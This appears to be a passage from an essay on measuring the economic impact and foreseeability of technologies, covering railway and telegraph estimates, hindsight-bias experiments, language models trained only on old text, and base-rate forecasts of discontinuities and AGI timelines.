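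Fogel eventually accepted this criticism, and a correction of this kind reduced his agricultural estimate by 28 per cent. He was arguing that railways were not indispensable, so an estimate that was too high did not weaken his case.

A more serious problem was that the estimate left out spillovers, which made it too low. In 1969 the economic historian Paul David argued that cheap transport lets other businesses grow, and that some of them can produce more cheaply at a larger scale. He suggested that the full benefit could be ten times the social saving. He gave no examples, but Leunig suggests Sears, whose mail-order catalogue ran to 786 pages by 1897. Sears could buy and store goods on that scale only because it could send them quickly and reliably to customers across the country.

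It is also hard to know how good the alternative would have become. Fogel assumed that rates for shipping by water would stay the same, but busier canals might have become congested or attracted larger, cheaper boats. Without railways, engineers might also have invented something else, and historians cannot know what it would have been.

### Measuring the railway through land prices

Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck avoided having to assume that land lost all its value at 40 miles from water. They calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of American counties, by rail, water and wagon, and used the results to estimate each county's "market access". In simplified form:

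market access of county o = Σ_d N_d × τ_od^(−θ)

N_d is the population of county d, τ_od is the cost of trading with it, and θ measures how strongly costs discourage trade. A county's market access rises when it becomes cheaper to trade with other places, especially populous ones. A new railway can improve market access in a county hundreds of miles away, so this method includes effects that a comparison of counties with and without railways would miss.

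Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) measured how much American farmland rose in value as market access improved between 1870 and 1890. They estimate that removing all railways in 1890 would have reduced the total value of this farmland by 60 per cent, and that extra canals or better country roads could have prevented only a limited part of the loss.

The estimated 60 per cent loss in farmland value without the railway equals only 3.2 per cent of GNP, because the annual return on all the country's farmland was worth only about 5.35 per cent of GNP. The same evidence can therefore make the railway look essential to the value of farmland, and far more important than in Fogel's result, yet modest as a share of GNP. The method also leaves out gains that did not raise the price of farmland, including any effect on the growth of technology.

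### Why one later estimate is so much larger

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, added gains from the expansion of other industries. In a perfectly efficient economy, firms expand until the last dollar they spend on labour, materials and equipment produces just a dollar's worth of goods. American manufacturers in the later nineteenth century seem to have stopped expanding well before that point. In the average county, they spent only about 80 cents for every dollar of revenue. Possible reasons include difficulty borrowing and the power to charge high prices.

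Suppose a railway leads a county's factories to use $80 more of inputs and make $100 more of goods. The extra $20 is a gain to society, but Fogel's method leaves it out because it isn't a saving on transport, and the method based on land values leaves it out because the owners of farmland don't receive it. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that better market access led factories to produce more, though not more efficiently, and that this was valuable because they had been producing too little.

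The national gain from railways depends mostly on what would have happened to the population without them. If it had stayed the same, productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 per cent lower. Hornbeck and Rotemberg add this to Fogel's 2.7 per cent for transport costs, for a total about three times his estimate. If people had instead stayed away or left until the remaining workers were as well off as workers actually were in 1890, the population would have been 66 per cent smaller and productivity 26.7 per cent lower. That loss equals about twelve years of growth at the rate manufacturing achieved in the period.

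| Estimate for 1890 | What it counts | Loss without railways |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel | Cost of moving farm goods | At most 2.7% of GNP |
| Fogel, extended | Cost of moving all freight | At most 4.7% of GNP |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Value of farmland | 3.2% of GNP |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same population | Lost production in other industries | 5.5% of productivity |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, smaller population | Lost production in other industries | 26.7% of productivity |

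The 26.7 per cent figure is probably too high for a realistic America without railways, since the authors expect the true loss to lie between their two extremes. They put the loss at 14 per cent if the population had been a third smaller, roughly the effect of removing immigrants and their American-born children. The 26.7 per cent figure also describes the United States rather than the world, because many of the missing people would presumably have lived and worked elsewhere.

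But the 5.5 per cent figure can make the railway seem less important than it was. In the same scenario without the railway, the same number of people crowd into the areas near water and pay more for goods, and workers' real wages fall by almost a third.

The larger estimates also depend on extending evidence from factories to the rest of the economy. If only manufacturing had been producing too little, the estimated loss would fall from 26.7 to 16.5 per cent. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's 99 per cent confidence interval, from 24.67 to 26.87 per cent, covers only uncertainty in the county data. Their assumptions about migration and the other industries affect the estimate much more.

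### The Atlantic telegraph and the price of cotton

Researchers can sometimes observe the world without a technology, whereas historians of the railway have to imagine it. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, compared the cotton trade in the year before the Atlantic telegraph opened with the year after. Until 28 July 1866, news crossed the ocean by steamship, usually in about ten days. The cable reduced this to about one day.

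Merchants bought cotton in New York and shipped it to Liverpool to sell to British mills. They had to guess what it would fetch on arrival. Before the telegraph, news of rising demand in Liverpool took more than a week to reach New York, so merchants shipped too little cotton and the price in Liverpool climbed. With the telegraph, they could respond the next day.

Steinwender used the *New York Times* and the *Liverpool Mercury* to collect cotton prices, shipments and the arrival dates of news for 604 working days. The average gap between the two cities' prices fell by 35 per cent, from 2.56 to 1.65 pence a pound, and its variance fell by 93 per cent. Cotton also became cheaper, so the average gap fell only from about 16 to 14 per cent of the New York price. The fall in variance is therefore stronger evidence of impact than the fall in the average gap.

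The American Civil War had ended only three months before the data begin, so the trade might have been settling down anyway. Steinwender also looked at variation within each year. Bad weather sometimes delayed the steamships before the cable opened, and technical faults sometimes interrupted the cable afterwards. Prices in the two cities differed more when news was older, whatever had caused the delay. This makes the end of the war a much less likely explanation for the result.

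She then estimated how much the trade lost because merchants had sent the wrong amount of cotton. For each shipment, the loss is at least

(p_L − p_N − τ)² ÷ 2(b_D + b_S)

where p_L is the price in Liverpool when the cotton arrives, p_N is the price in New York when it leaves, and τ is the cost of transport. The terms b_D and b_S measure how strongly prices respond to the quantity demanded and supplied. Because the formula squares the gap, an error of two pence costs four times as much as an error of one penny, so merchants gain a lot from avoiding large mistakes.

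The telegraph's benefit was about 8 per cent of the annual value of American cotton exports, with a confidence interval from 4 to 13 per cent. About three-quarters of it came from the steadier price gap. If the other American cotton ports gained as much as New York and no other goods gained, it was worth about 3 per cent of total American exports. The cable put message speed more than a thousand years ahead of its trend, and its effect on the trade that probably needed it most was useful but limited.

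The estimate covers only the first year, so it leaves out later developments such as cotton futures, which let merchants agree a price while the cargo was still at sea, and savings from keeping less cotton in warehouses. It also excludes the cable's value to diplomats, newspapers and families.

The method also relies on the timing of the cable's success being a surprise. Steinwender argues that after almost ten years of broken cables, merchants could not have known when a connection would succeed. If they had known the date, they might have changed their behaviour beforehand, and the comparison would have missed part of the effect. Only the timing surprised them, though, since they had watched four earlier attempts.

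### Verdicts that come too early

An estimate of a technology's impact applies to a particular date. Leunig cites Nick von Tunzelmann's calculation that steam engines were worth only about 0.2 per cent of British GDP in 1800, nearly ninety years after Newcomen's first engine. By a separate estimate, better toll roads were worth about eight times as much in 1815, but few historians would conclude that toll roads mattered more than steam in the long run.

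Paul David studied a similar delay with electricity. In the 1980s, economists were puzzled that productivity grew slowly while computers improved quickly. David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that the same thing had happened with the dynamo, which generates electric current. In an earlier version, David (1989) imagined an observer in 1900 complaining that dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

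One reason for the delay was that few people used electricity yet. According to David's figures, quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, about 3 per cent of American homes had electric light at the turn of the century, twenty years after Edison's lamp. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners first replaced only the engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the factory, because they could then arrange machines to suit the work instead of the shafts. Electric motors did not supply half of factory power until around 1920, and the main effect on manufacturing productivity followed in the early 1920s, about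 forty years after the first power stations.

An economist who measured the impact of electric motors in 1900 could have been right to find almost none, but wrong to conclude that the technology would never have much. The impact of railways also grew over time. Hornbeck and Rotemberg calculate that the America of 1890 would have lost 26.7 per cent without any railways, and 22.3 per cent with only the railways of 1850.

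David's account does not show that every disappointing technology will eventually succeed. Supporters of the flying car could have made the same argument at any time in the past century. The argument is more persuasive when people can identify the cause of the delay, such as the layout of factories, and see that somebody is changing it.

### Was electricity a general-purpose technology?

Economists often use electricity as a leading example of a general-purpose technology, so Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas checked whether the patent record supports this. In *Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?* (2004), they compared electrical patents from the 1920s with patents in other fields, using citations from patents granted about fifty years later or more. If electricity prompted inventions across the economy, those citations should come from many different fields. The usual measure of this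 is

generality = 1 − Σ s_j²

where s_j is the share of a patent's citations that come from field j. A patent whose citations all come from one field scores 0, and one whose citations are spread evenly over five fields scores 0.8.

Electrical patents covered a broader range of subjects when granted, but they scored lower for generality than patents in other fields and received fewer citations.

This is a reason to doubt that electricity prompted an unusually wide range of later inventions, but not a reason to doubt that people used it widely. Patent citations don't record uses such as a factory owner rearranging machines around electric motors. The test also begins decades after the basic inventions of Edison and Tesla, so it misses any influence that had faded by the 1970s. Electricity may have changed the economy mostly through its use, while chemistry or some other field did more to inspire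 new patents.

### How large is a high impact?

Historians have no agreed threshold for calling an impact high, so they can disagree even when the percentage is reliable. Fogel thought 4.7 per cent of GNP was small enough to deny that railways had been decisive. Leunig calculates that Ford's production line was worth about 1 per cent of American GDP by 1916, and calls that a large number.

Fogel and Leunig were judging against different standards. Fogel was answering historians who thought that American growth had depended on the railway, while Leunig was impressed that one firm's method of making one car could matter so much within a decade. Leunig's figure assumes that Ford would have sold all 577,036 of that year's cars at the much higher 1909 price, so the true gain was probably well below 1 per cent.

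The estimates also cover things too different to support a ranking of the seven test technologies. The railway figures cover a whole economy, the telegraph figure covers one trade, and the Ford figure covers a way of making cars rather than the car. Leunig warns that even studies of railways are hard to compare, because scholars chose different dates and assumptions. Fishlow's estimate for American railways in 1890 was about twice Fogel's, though both used the same basic method.

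None of these calculations depends on whether anyone foresaw the technology's effects. The railway's social saving in 1890 would be the same whether every engineer in 1800 had predicted it or none had. The estimates therefore can't show whether surprising technologies tend to matter more than expected ones.

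## Experiments on hindsight

Anyone who now classifies the aeroplane as expected or unexpected knows that it flew. Even someone who relies on written predictions knows the outcome when choosing which ones to use and judging how seriously people took them. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Psychologists measure it by comparing the judgements of people who know the outcome with those of people who don't.

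### Fischhoff's experiments

The standard design comes from a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted 2003). Israeli students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then gave four possible outcomes probabilities that added up to 100 per cent.

Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four also read a final sentence stating what had happened, which was different for each group. Three of those groups received false information, so the design shows the effect of believing an outcome whether or not it was true.

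| Outcome of the war | Average probability from students told no outcome | Average probability from students told it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than students who were not told what had happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. Hearing that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the increase was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

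The students also rated the importance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students told of a British victory rated it 5.8 on average, compared with 4.1 for those told of a Gurkha victory and 4.3 for those not told the outcome.

Raising an estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) gives the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Someone who has drawn two of each, replacing each ball, might put the chance of drawing blue next at 50 per cent. If the next ball is blue, that estimate should rise. It would rise to 57 per cent if every mixture was equally likely at the start. Similarly, the Wrights' success was good evidence that flight was easier than Newcomb had thought, but it is a mistake to believe that one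 would have known this in 1902.

Fischhoff tested for that mistake in two further experiments. In the first, he told students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they had not known it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who didn't know it. In the second, he asked another class to guess what uninformed students at other universities had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who did not. This last task is the closest to a historian's, because a historian also has to work out what other people expected.

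### Remembering predictions about Nixon

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also studied how well people remember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. Weeks or months later, without warning, they asked the same students to recall the probabilities they had given, and then to say which events they thought had happened.

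For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after three to six months. The effect was weaker for events they believed had not happened, where 57 per cent mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had.

Some of these errors could be ordinary forgetting, since people who can't remember an extreme number may guess one nearer the middle. But forgetting alone should affect both kinds of event alike. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted separate lines to the two kinds:

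- believed to have happened: remembered probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability
- believed not to have happened: remembered probability = 7 + 0.63 × original probability

These lines imply that a student who had originally estimated 50 per cent would typically remember saying about 72 per cent if they thought the event had happened, and about 39 per cent if they thought it had not.

Some events were large surprises when judged against the students' original predictions. Students believed that 10 per cent of the events they had given no chance had happened. Yet according to the predictions they remembered making, hardly any unlikely event had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people who forget such surprises will see little need to improve their predictions. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a look back at the 1975 paper, similarly warns that a past that seems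 free of surprises can leave people overconfident about the future.

Only about half of the students who made predictions were in class for the second questionnaire. The researchers posted it to the others and got some replies, but those who never answered may have differed from those who did.

### How large is the effect?

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) reviewed 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found that estimates made with and without knowledge of the outcome differed by an average of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations when the two groups are equally large. If estimates follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.39 standard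 deviations means that about 65 per cent of people who know the outcome give a higher estimate than the average person who doesn't.

The average may be somewhat too high for historical judgements. Both reviews found larger effects in studies that used "almanac" questions, which test general knowledge. Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller effects for real events and case histories.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have given mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists one success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 participants and a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. It also lists two failures. In one, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no statistically significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a difference of only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all their comparisons.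 The other may not be independent, because the result FORRT quotes for it almost exactly matches the wording of the Brazilian study's summary. The bias is well supported overall, but a historian should not assume that it is as strong in every reader as Fischhoff found.

### Remedies

Fischhoff suggests that people fit a reported outcome into what they already know, and then find it hard to imagine that things could have gone differently. He compares this to solving a maze backwards, which can hide the places where someone entering from the front would get lost. An obvious remedy is to consider how other outcomes could have come about. Before judging how foreseeable the aeroplane was, for example, a historian could describe how the Wright brothers might have given up in 1901.

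There is little evidence that remedies for hindsight bias work. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies which tried to reduce the bias did not produce smaller effects than other studies. This result combines different methods, so considering alternative outcomes might still help in some circumstances. Warning people does not seem to be enough. According to *I knew it all along*, the bias persisted in a 1977 study even though Fischhoff told participants about it and instructed them to avoid it.

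Making a prediction does little to prevent hindsight bias if people later rely on memory. In the Nixon study, students who had made predictions and later tried to recall them showed much the same bias as students who had made none and had to imagine what they would have said. Looking up a dated written prediction avoids the problem.

### Inevitable inventions and foolish experts

Few experiments on hindsight have used technologies. The events in Fischhoff's 1975 experiments were a war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases of psychotherapy. Conclusions about how people judge inventions in hindsight are therefore mostly inferred from experiments on other kinds of events.

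The inference is plausible for technologies that people were already discussing. A historian who knows that the Wrights flew may give a lot of weight to Lilienthal's glides and treat the crash of Langley's aircraft into the Potomac as a minor setback. If nobody had flown by 1950, the same historian might present Langley's failure as proof that Newcomb was right. This would be the same kind of change Fischhoff found in the ratings of the British officers' caution.

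Suppose a historian thinks that in 1900 there was a 50 per cent chance of powered flight within ten years. If knowing the outcome doubled the historian's estimate of the odds, the historian would have said 33 per cent without that knowledge. This only illustrates the possible size of the error, since someone who has spent years in the archives may be more or less biased than a student who has read one paragraph.

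The experiments provide less evidence about inventions that nobody had thought of, because Fischhoff asked his participants to judge outcomes he had already listed for them. He did not test whether knowing about X-rays makes people think someone in 1890 could easily have imagined them.

Stories about famous wrong predictions make technologies look more surprising than they were, which is the opposite of hindsight bias. Suppose that 60 of 100 engineers in 1900 expected powered flight within twenty years and 40 did not. A book that quotes five of the 40 will make flight look like a complete surprise, even though every quotation is accurate. Quoting five of the 60 instead would make it look widely expected. The hindsight experiments did not measure this effect of selection.

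The two distortions can also reinforce each other. Writers keep citing Newcomb's article because it is entertaining now that flight seems obvious. Readers may then conclude both that flight was easy to foresee and that hardly any expert foresaw it. Taleb's third criterion covers only the first of these errors.

### Models that know only old text

The ideal judge of what was foreseeable in 1900 would have read everything published by then and nothing published since. Several research teams are building language models that come closer to this ideal than any living person could. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict which words come next. If all the text dates from before 1900, the model should reflect what writers knew by then.

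Telling an ordinary model to pretend that it is 1900 is a poor substitute. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) prompted leading models to write as people of an earlier period, with unconvincing results. Further training on about 200 passages from the period brought one model's style much closer, but readers could still tell its writing from real examples. A modern model that seems to predict the aeroplane may have been trained on text about it, a problem researchers call lookahead bias.

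Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe Talkie, a model trained on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They gave it short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events from a *New York Times* feature and measured how improbable it found the wording:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

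A byte is usually one letter, space or punctuation mark. Talkie's average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. They trained TypewriterLM on text published between 1700 and 1913. For this model and others like it, surprise began to rise around the last year of each model's training text. Surprise stayed roughly flat for a modern model, whose training text presumably covered all the events.

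These scores measure the probability of a sentence's wording, not of the event it describes. A 100-byte sentence with a score of 1 bit per byte has a probability of 2^(−100), because the probability is spread over all the sentences someone could write. The score also depends on style. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test about everyday situations in old-fashioned prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36 to 40 per cent, while a modern model's fell from 66 to 54. A description of an event in 1960 may therefore get a higher score from a date-limited model partly because its names and phrases are new.

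To estimate what was foreseeable, researchers could use the vocabulary of 1900 to describe some things that later happened and some that did not. One description might be of passengers flying across the Atlantic, and another of passengers taking a train through a tunnel beneath it. If the model usually gave higher probabilities to the things that happened, the text of the time must have contained useful clues. Repeating the test on models whose training text stops in 1880, 1890 and 1900 could show when the aeroplane began to look likely.

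Levine and colleagues propose a harder test, in which a model tries to arrive at later inventions by itself. Their examples include Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind the photocopier. They report no results for these. Success would be strong evidence that the necessary ideas were already available. But people can expect a flying machine without being able to design one, so failure would not show that the invention was unforeseeable.

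### Leaks, missing sources and weak models

The biggest danger is that text from after the cutoff date gets into the training data. An earlier, smaller version of Talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced their model's information about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to the way libraries catalogue journals. Libraries may date a journal by its first issue, so later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 passed the filter.

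They also asked several models about individual events. In the table, the lower figure in each range counts only answers with both the right year and correct further details. The higher figure counts all answers with correct further details, regardless of the year.

| Model | Last year of text | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5–53.3% | 0–0.9% |
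| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6–13.5% | 0–0.2% |

The low leakage rates may understate the problem. TypewriterLM gives fully correct answers for only 6 per cent of the events it should know, so it would probably fail to recall many events that had leaked into its text. Even if the general rate is low, one leaked article about helicopters could be enough to spoil a test on that invention.

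Developers can also introduce later ideas when they teach a model to hold a conversation. Talkie's developers used a modern model to judge its answers, and after this training an early version wrote in the style of internet lists. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by limiting the example answers almost entirely to words from the historical passages on which they were based.

Even a model with no leaks would represent only sources that have survived and been scanned. About 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library. We could use such a model to learn what a well-read American might have inferred, but not what most people believed. It would also lack private knowledge, such as Szilard's secret patent on the chain reaction.

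Finally, these models are much weaker than modern ones. Software that converts scanned pages to text makes many mistakes, and Levine and colleagues found that models trained on its raw output learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. They also trained a modern model on web text, using the same design and amount of computation as Talkie. Talkie did worse than this model on average, even after they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. If Talkie fails to anticipate an invention, the reason may be its limited ability rather than a lack of clues in its training text.

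Date-limited models might also help people imagine the past more accurately. Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to talk with either Talkie or a modern model and predict its moral judgements. Those who used Talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral than people today. Researchers could test the same way whether talking with such a model reduces hindsight bias about inventions. They would need to compare participants' answers with predictions from the time, because a model with too little information from the period could make inventions seem more surprising than they were.

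## Turning past surprises into probabilities

To turn past surprises into a forecast, a forecaster chooses a reference class, calculates what share of its members had the feature in question, and adjusts that base rate for how the new case differs. The arithmetic is simple, but the choices made at each step can change the answer severalfold.

Much of this work is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. There are no earlier AGIs to count, so forecasters have to use rates from other technologies.

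### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

AI Impacts had focused on cases that seemed discontinuous. To avoid that focus, Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a list on the history of technology that Wikipedia's editors had compiled for other reasons. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had included a discontinuity.

| Sempere's judgement | Technologies |
|---|---|
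| Had a discontinuity | 19 |
| Might have had one | 13 |
| Probably had none | 18 |

Sempere called 12 of the 19 discontinuities big, which gives a base rate of 24 per cent across all 50 cases. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 14 to 37 per cent, even if every judgement was right. He also guessed that a third of the 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard for a large, robust jump. That would leave 4 out of 50, or 8 per cent, which he rounds to about 10 per cent.

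He estimated when a jump might come by measuring how long each technology had existed before its first big jump. The average was 1,055 years from the first mention of the technology, which gives a chance of about 0.1 per cent a year. But that average includes the many centuries in which people could imagine flying but had no way to do it. He then left out printing and counted from 1750, or from when work on the technology began if that was later. The eleven remaining waits ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, which gives a chance of about 1 per cent a year. This rate applies only to technologies that do have a big jump. For a technology that may never have one, he multiplied the rate by 10 per cent and got 0.1 per cent a year.

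Sempere then adjusted for AI, giving it a 30 per cent chance of a large, robust discontinuity at some point and, if there was going to be one, a 2 per cent chance of it happening in any given year. Together these imply a chance of about 5.5 per cent over ten years. He said this method was not principled and that more thought might change the numbers substantially. The two adjustments multiply the yearly chance by six, so the result depends more on his judgement of AI than on the 50 cases.

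One of his reasons was GPT-3, a 2020 language model that he thought might have been a discontinuity. Critics replied that it continued a known trend. GPT-3 was about ten times the size of the largest earlier language model, but it performed roughly as well as researchers expected for its size. They argued that any jump was in how much a company was willing to spend.

### Objections to the count

Sempere suspected that somebody interested in discontinuities would see too many of them, and suggested pooling several people's judgements. The coding of the test technologies can vary by source. His 12 big discontinuities include the automobile and radio, but AI Impacts found no large robust jump in the records it examined for either. They could both be right, because AI Impacts measured the speed of cars and messages, while Sempere could consider any aspect of a technology that seemed to have changed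 abruptly.

One of the AI Impacts researchers raised a different problem, that some of the 50 categories are much broader than others. Robotics covers many technologies, for example, while condoms are a single product. A broad category is likely to contain a discontinuity even if discontinuities are very rare, so the share of categories with one overstates the rate for individual technologies. Sempere checked and found big discontinuities in 24 per cent of both the broad and the narrow categories. He found medium-sized ones in 29 per cent of the broad categories and 10 per cent of the narrow ones. The groups are too small to settle the question, and he used his own judgment to decide which categories were broad.

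The count also includes jumps at any point in a field's history, while many people want to know whether AI will jump at one particular point, such as when it first matches human abilities. A jump at one particular point is much less likely, so somebody could consistently put the chance of a jump at some point in AI's history at 24 per cent and the chance of one when AI first matches human abilities at 5 per cent.

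### AI Impacts on AGI

AI Impacts had already considered that more specific question in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which it wrote before its 2020 findings. At that time it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. It called the base rate for all technologies extremely low and found no convincing reason to expect a higher one for AGI. It left the question open because many others who had thought about it disagreed.

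Several of the arguments it rejected would apply to other technologies too. For example, a company that has developed one AGI system could quickly make many copies, which might suggest a sudden increase in the world's total intelligence. But companies can copy any software cheaply, and a new audio player doesn't transform music, because it replaces a slightly worse one that people already have. Similarly, copying would greatly amplify a jump in AI but not create one.

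Another argument is that steady technical progress might cross a threshold at which AI suddenly becomes far more valuable. AI Impacts answers with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel at just over 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the price would rise too and buyers would get only slightly better value for money. This answer works only if manufacturers know about the threshold beforehand. If they discovered it by accident, they could suddenly have a far more useful gun at little extra cost.

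The best-known argument is that AI could help improve AI, with each improvement making the next one faster. AI Impacts replied that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate events. It said a quantitative model showing very fast growth could change its mind. Its low estimate was therefore a starting point for weighing evidence about AI, and evidence of a loop that powerful would count heavily against the estimate.

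### Learning from years of failure

A forecaster can also base a probability on how long people have been trying to build something without success. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, uses this method to estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. The estimate is a prior, which is a probability held before considering more specific evidence, such as what current AI systems can do. Davidson's definition of AGI also requires that the software cost no more than a person doing the same work.

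He began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for cases where we know almost nothing. It gives an untried project a 50 per cent chance of success in its first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten, which is absurd for an ambitious research project. Davidson's solution was to let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, f. After n years of failure,

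chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (n + 1/f)

Suppose f is 1/300. AI research began in 1956, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of failure. The chance of success in 2021 was then 1 ÷ (64 + 300), or 1 in 364. Multiplying the chances of failure for each year from 2021 to 2036 gives a 95.8 per cent chance of no AGI by the end of 2036, and so a 4.2 per cent chance of success.

The 64 failures lowered the yearly chance only from 0.33 to 0.27 per cent, because anyone who expected AGI to take centuries would also have expected these failures. With Laplace's starting chance of 50 per cent, the same failures lower it to 1.5 per cent. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is far away. A forecaster who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5 per cent must have thought it very difficult from the start.

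The formula also assumes a certain degree of confidence in f. A forecaster who was less sure of f would lower the yearly chance faster with each failure. Within the range Davidson considers reasonable, the effect is small. With f at 1/300, the estimate for 2036 falls from 4.2 to 3.6 per cent.

### Choosing the first-year chance

Davidson used four reference classes to choose f, and called all the resulting arguments fairly weak.

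| Reference class | What it suggests about f | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; about 1/300 on a cautious view and 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or perhaps 1/300 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
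| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The two high-impact classes limit how optimistic a forecaster can be. Davidson supposed that researchers in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies, and he put the expected number to arrive within ten years at less than 0.5. If he had given each technology a high value of f, his method would have predicted that one of them would transform the world every few years.

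The chance that AGI arrives in a given year can't exceed the chance that some transformative technology does, so the record of technologies that transformed society gives an upper limit. Davidson assumed that history contained two such technologies, and that the chance of another rises with the pace of technological progress. Two cases are very few, and he concedes that there may be no past development with an impact comparable to AGI's.

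He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 for f, with 1/300 as his central estimate. The table shows the chance of AGI by 2036 for several values of f and several possible start dates.

| First-year chance | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 | Start in 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
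| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

A start in 2000 reflects the view that serious attempts began only when researchers could afford computers about as powerful as the brain. A start in 1650 reflects the fact that philosophers were then beginning to represent reasoning with symbols. The 5000 BC column reflects the view that humans have always tried to automate their work, but Davidson considers it misleading because it gives a year in ancient Egypt the same weight as a year of modern research.

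The start date makes little difference if f is low, but increasing f from 1/1,000 to 1/50 raises the estimate for a 1956 start eightfold. The choice of f depends mostly on how much weight the forecaster gives each reference class, and counting past cases cannot determine those weights.

Davidson also measured effort by the work of researchers and by the computation used to develop AI. With central values for the inputs, he estimated the chance of AGI by 2036 at 4 per cent when he counted calendar years, 8 per cent when he counted researchers' work, and 15 per cent when he counted computation. The last two estimates were higher because he expected the number of researchers and the amount of computation to grow quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain an unusually large share of all the attempts ever made. Combining these approaches, and allowing a 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible,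 he estimated 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. He found anything from 1 to 18 per cent plausible for 2036.

### Criticism of the prior

A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer by the research group Epoch AI, called the prior useless, objecting that building AGI has no clear-cut "first trial" and that the probability of success on one trial couldn't be applied to all later ones. Research does accumulate, so a year of work in 2020 was very different from a year of work in 1956. Davidson, whose model the explainer covers, admits that a constant chance of success is unrealistic. He compared his model with others in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades the models' yearly probabilities of success were within a factor of two of each other. But he tested only a few such models, and all of them leave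 open how many steps remain.

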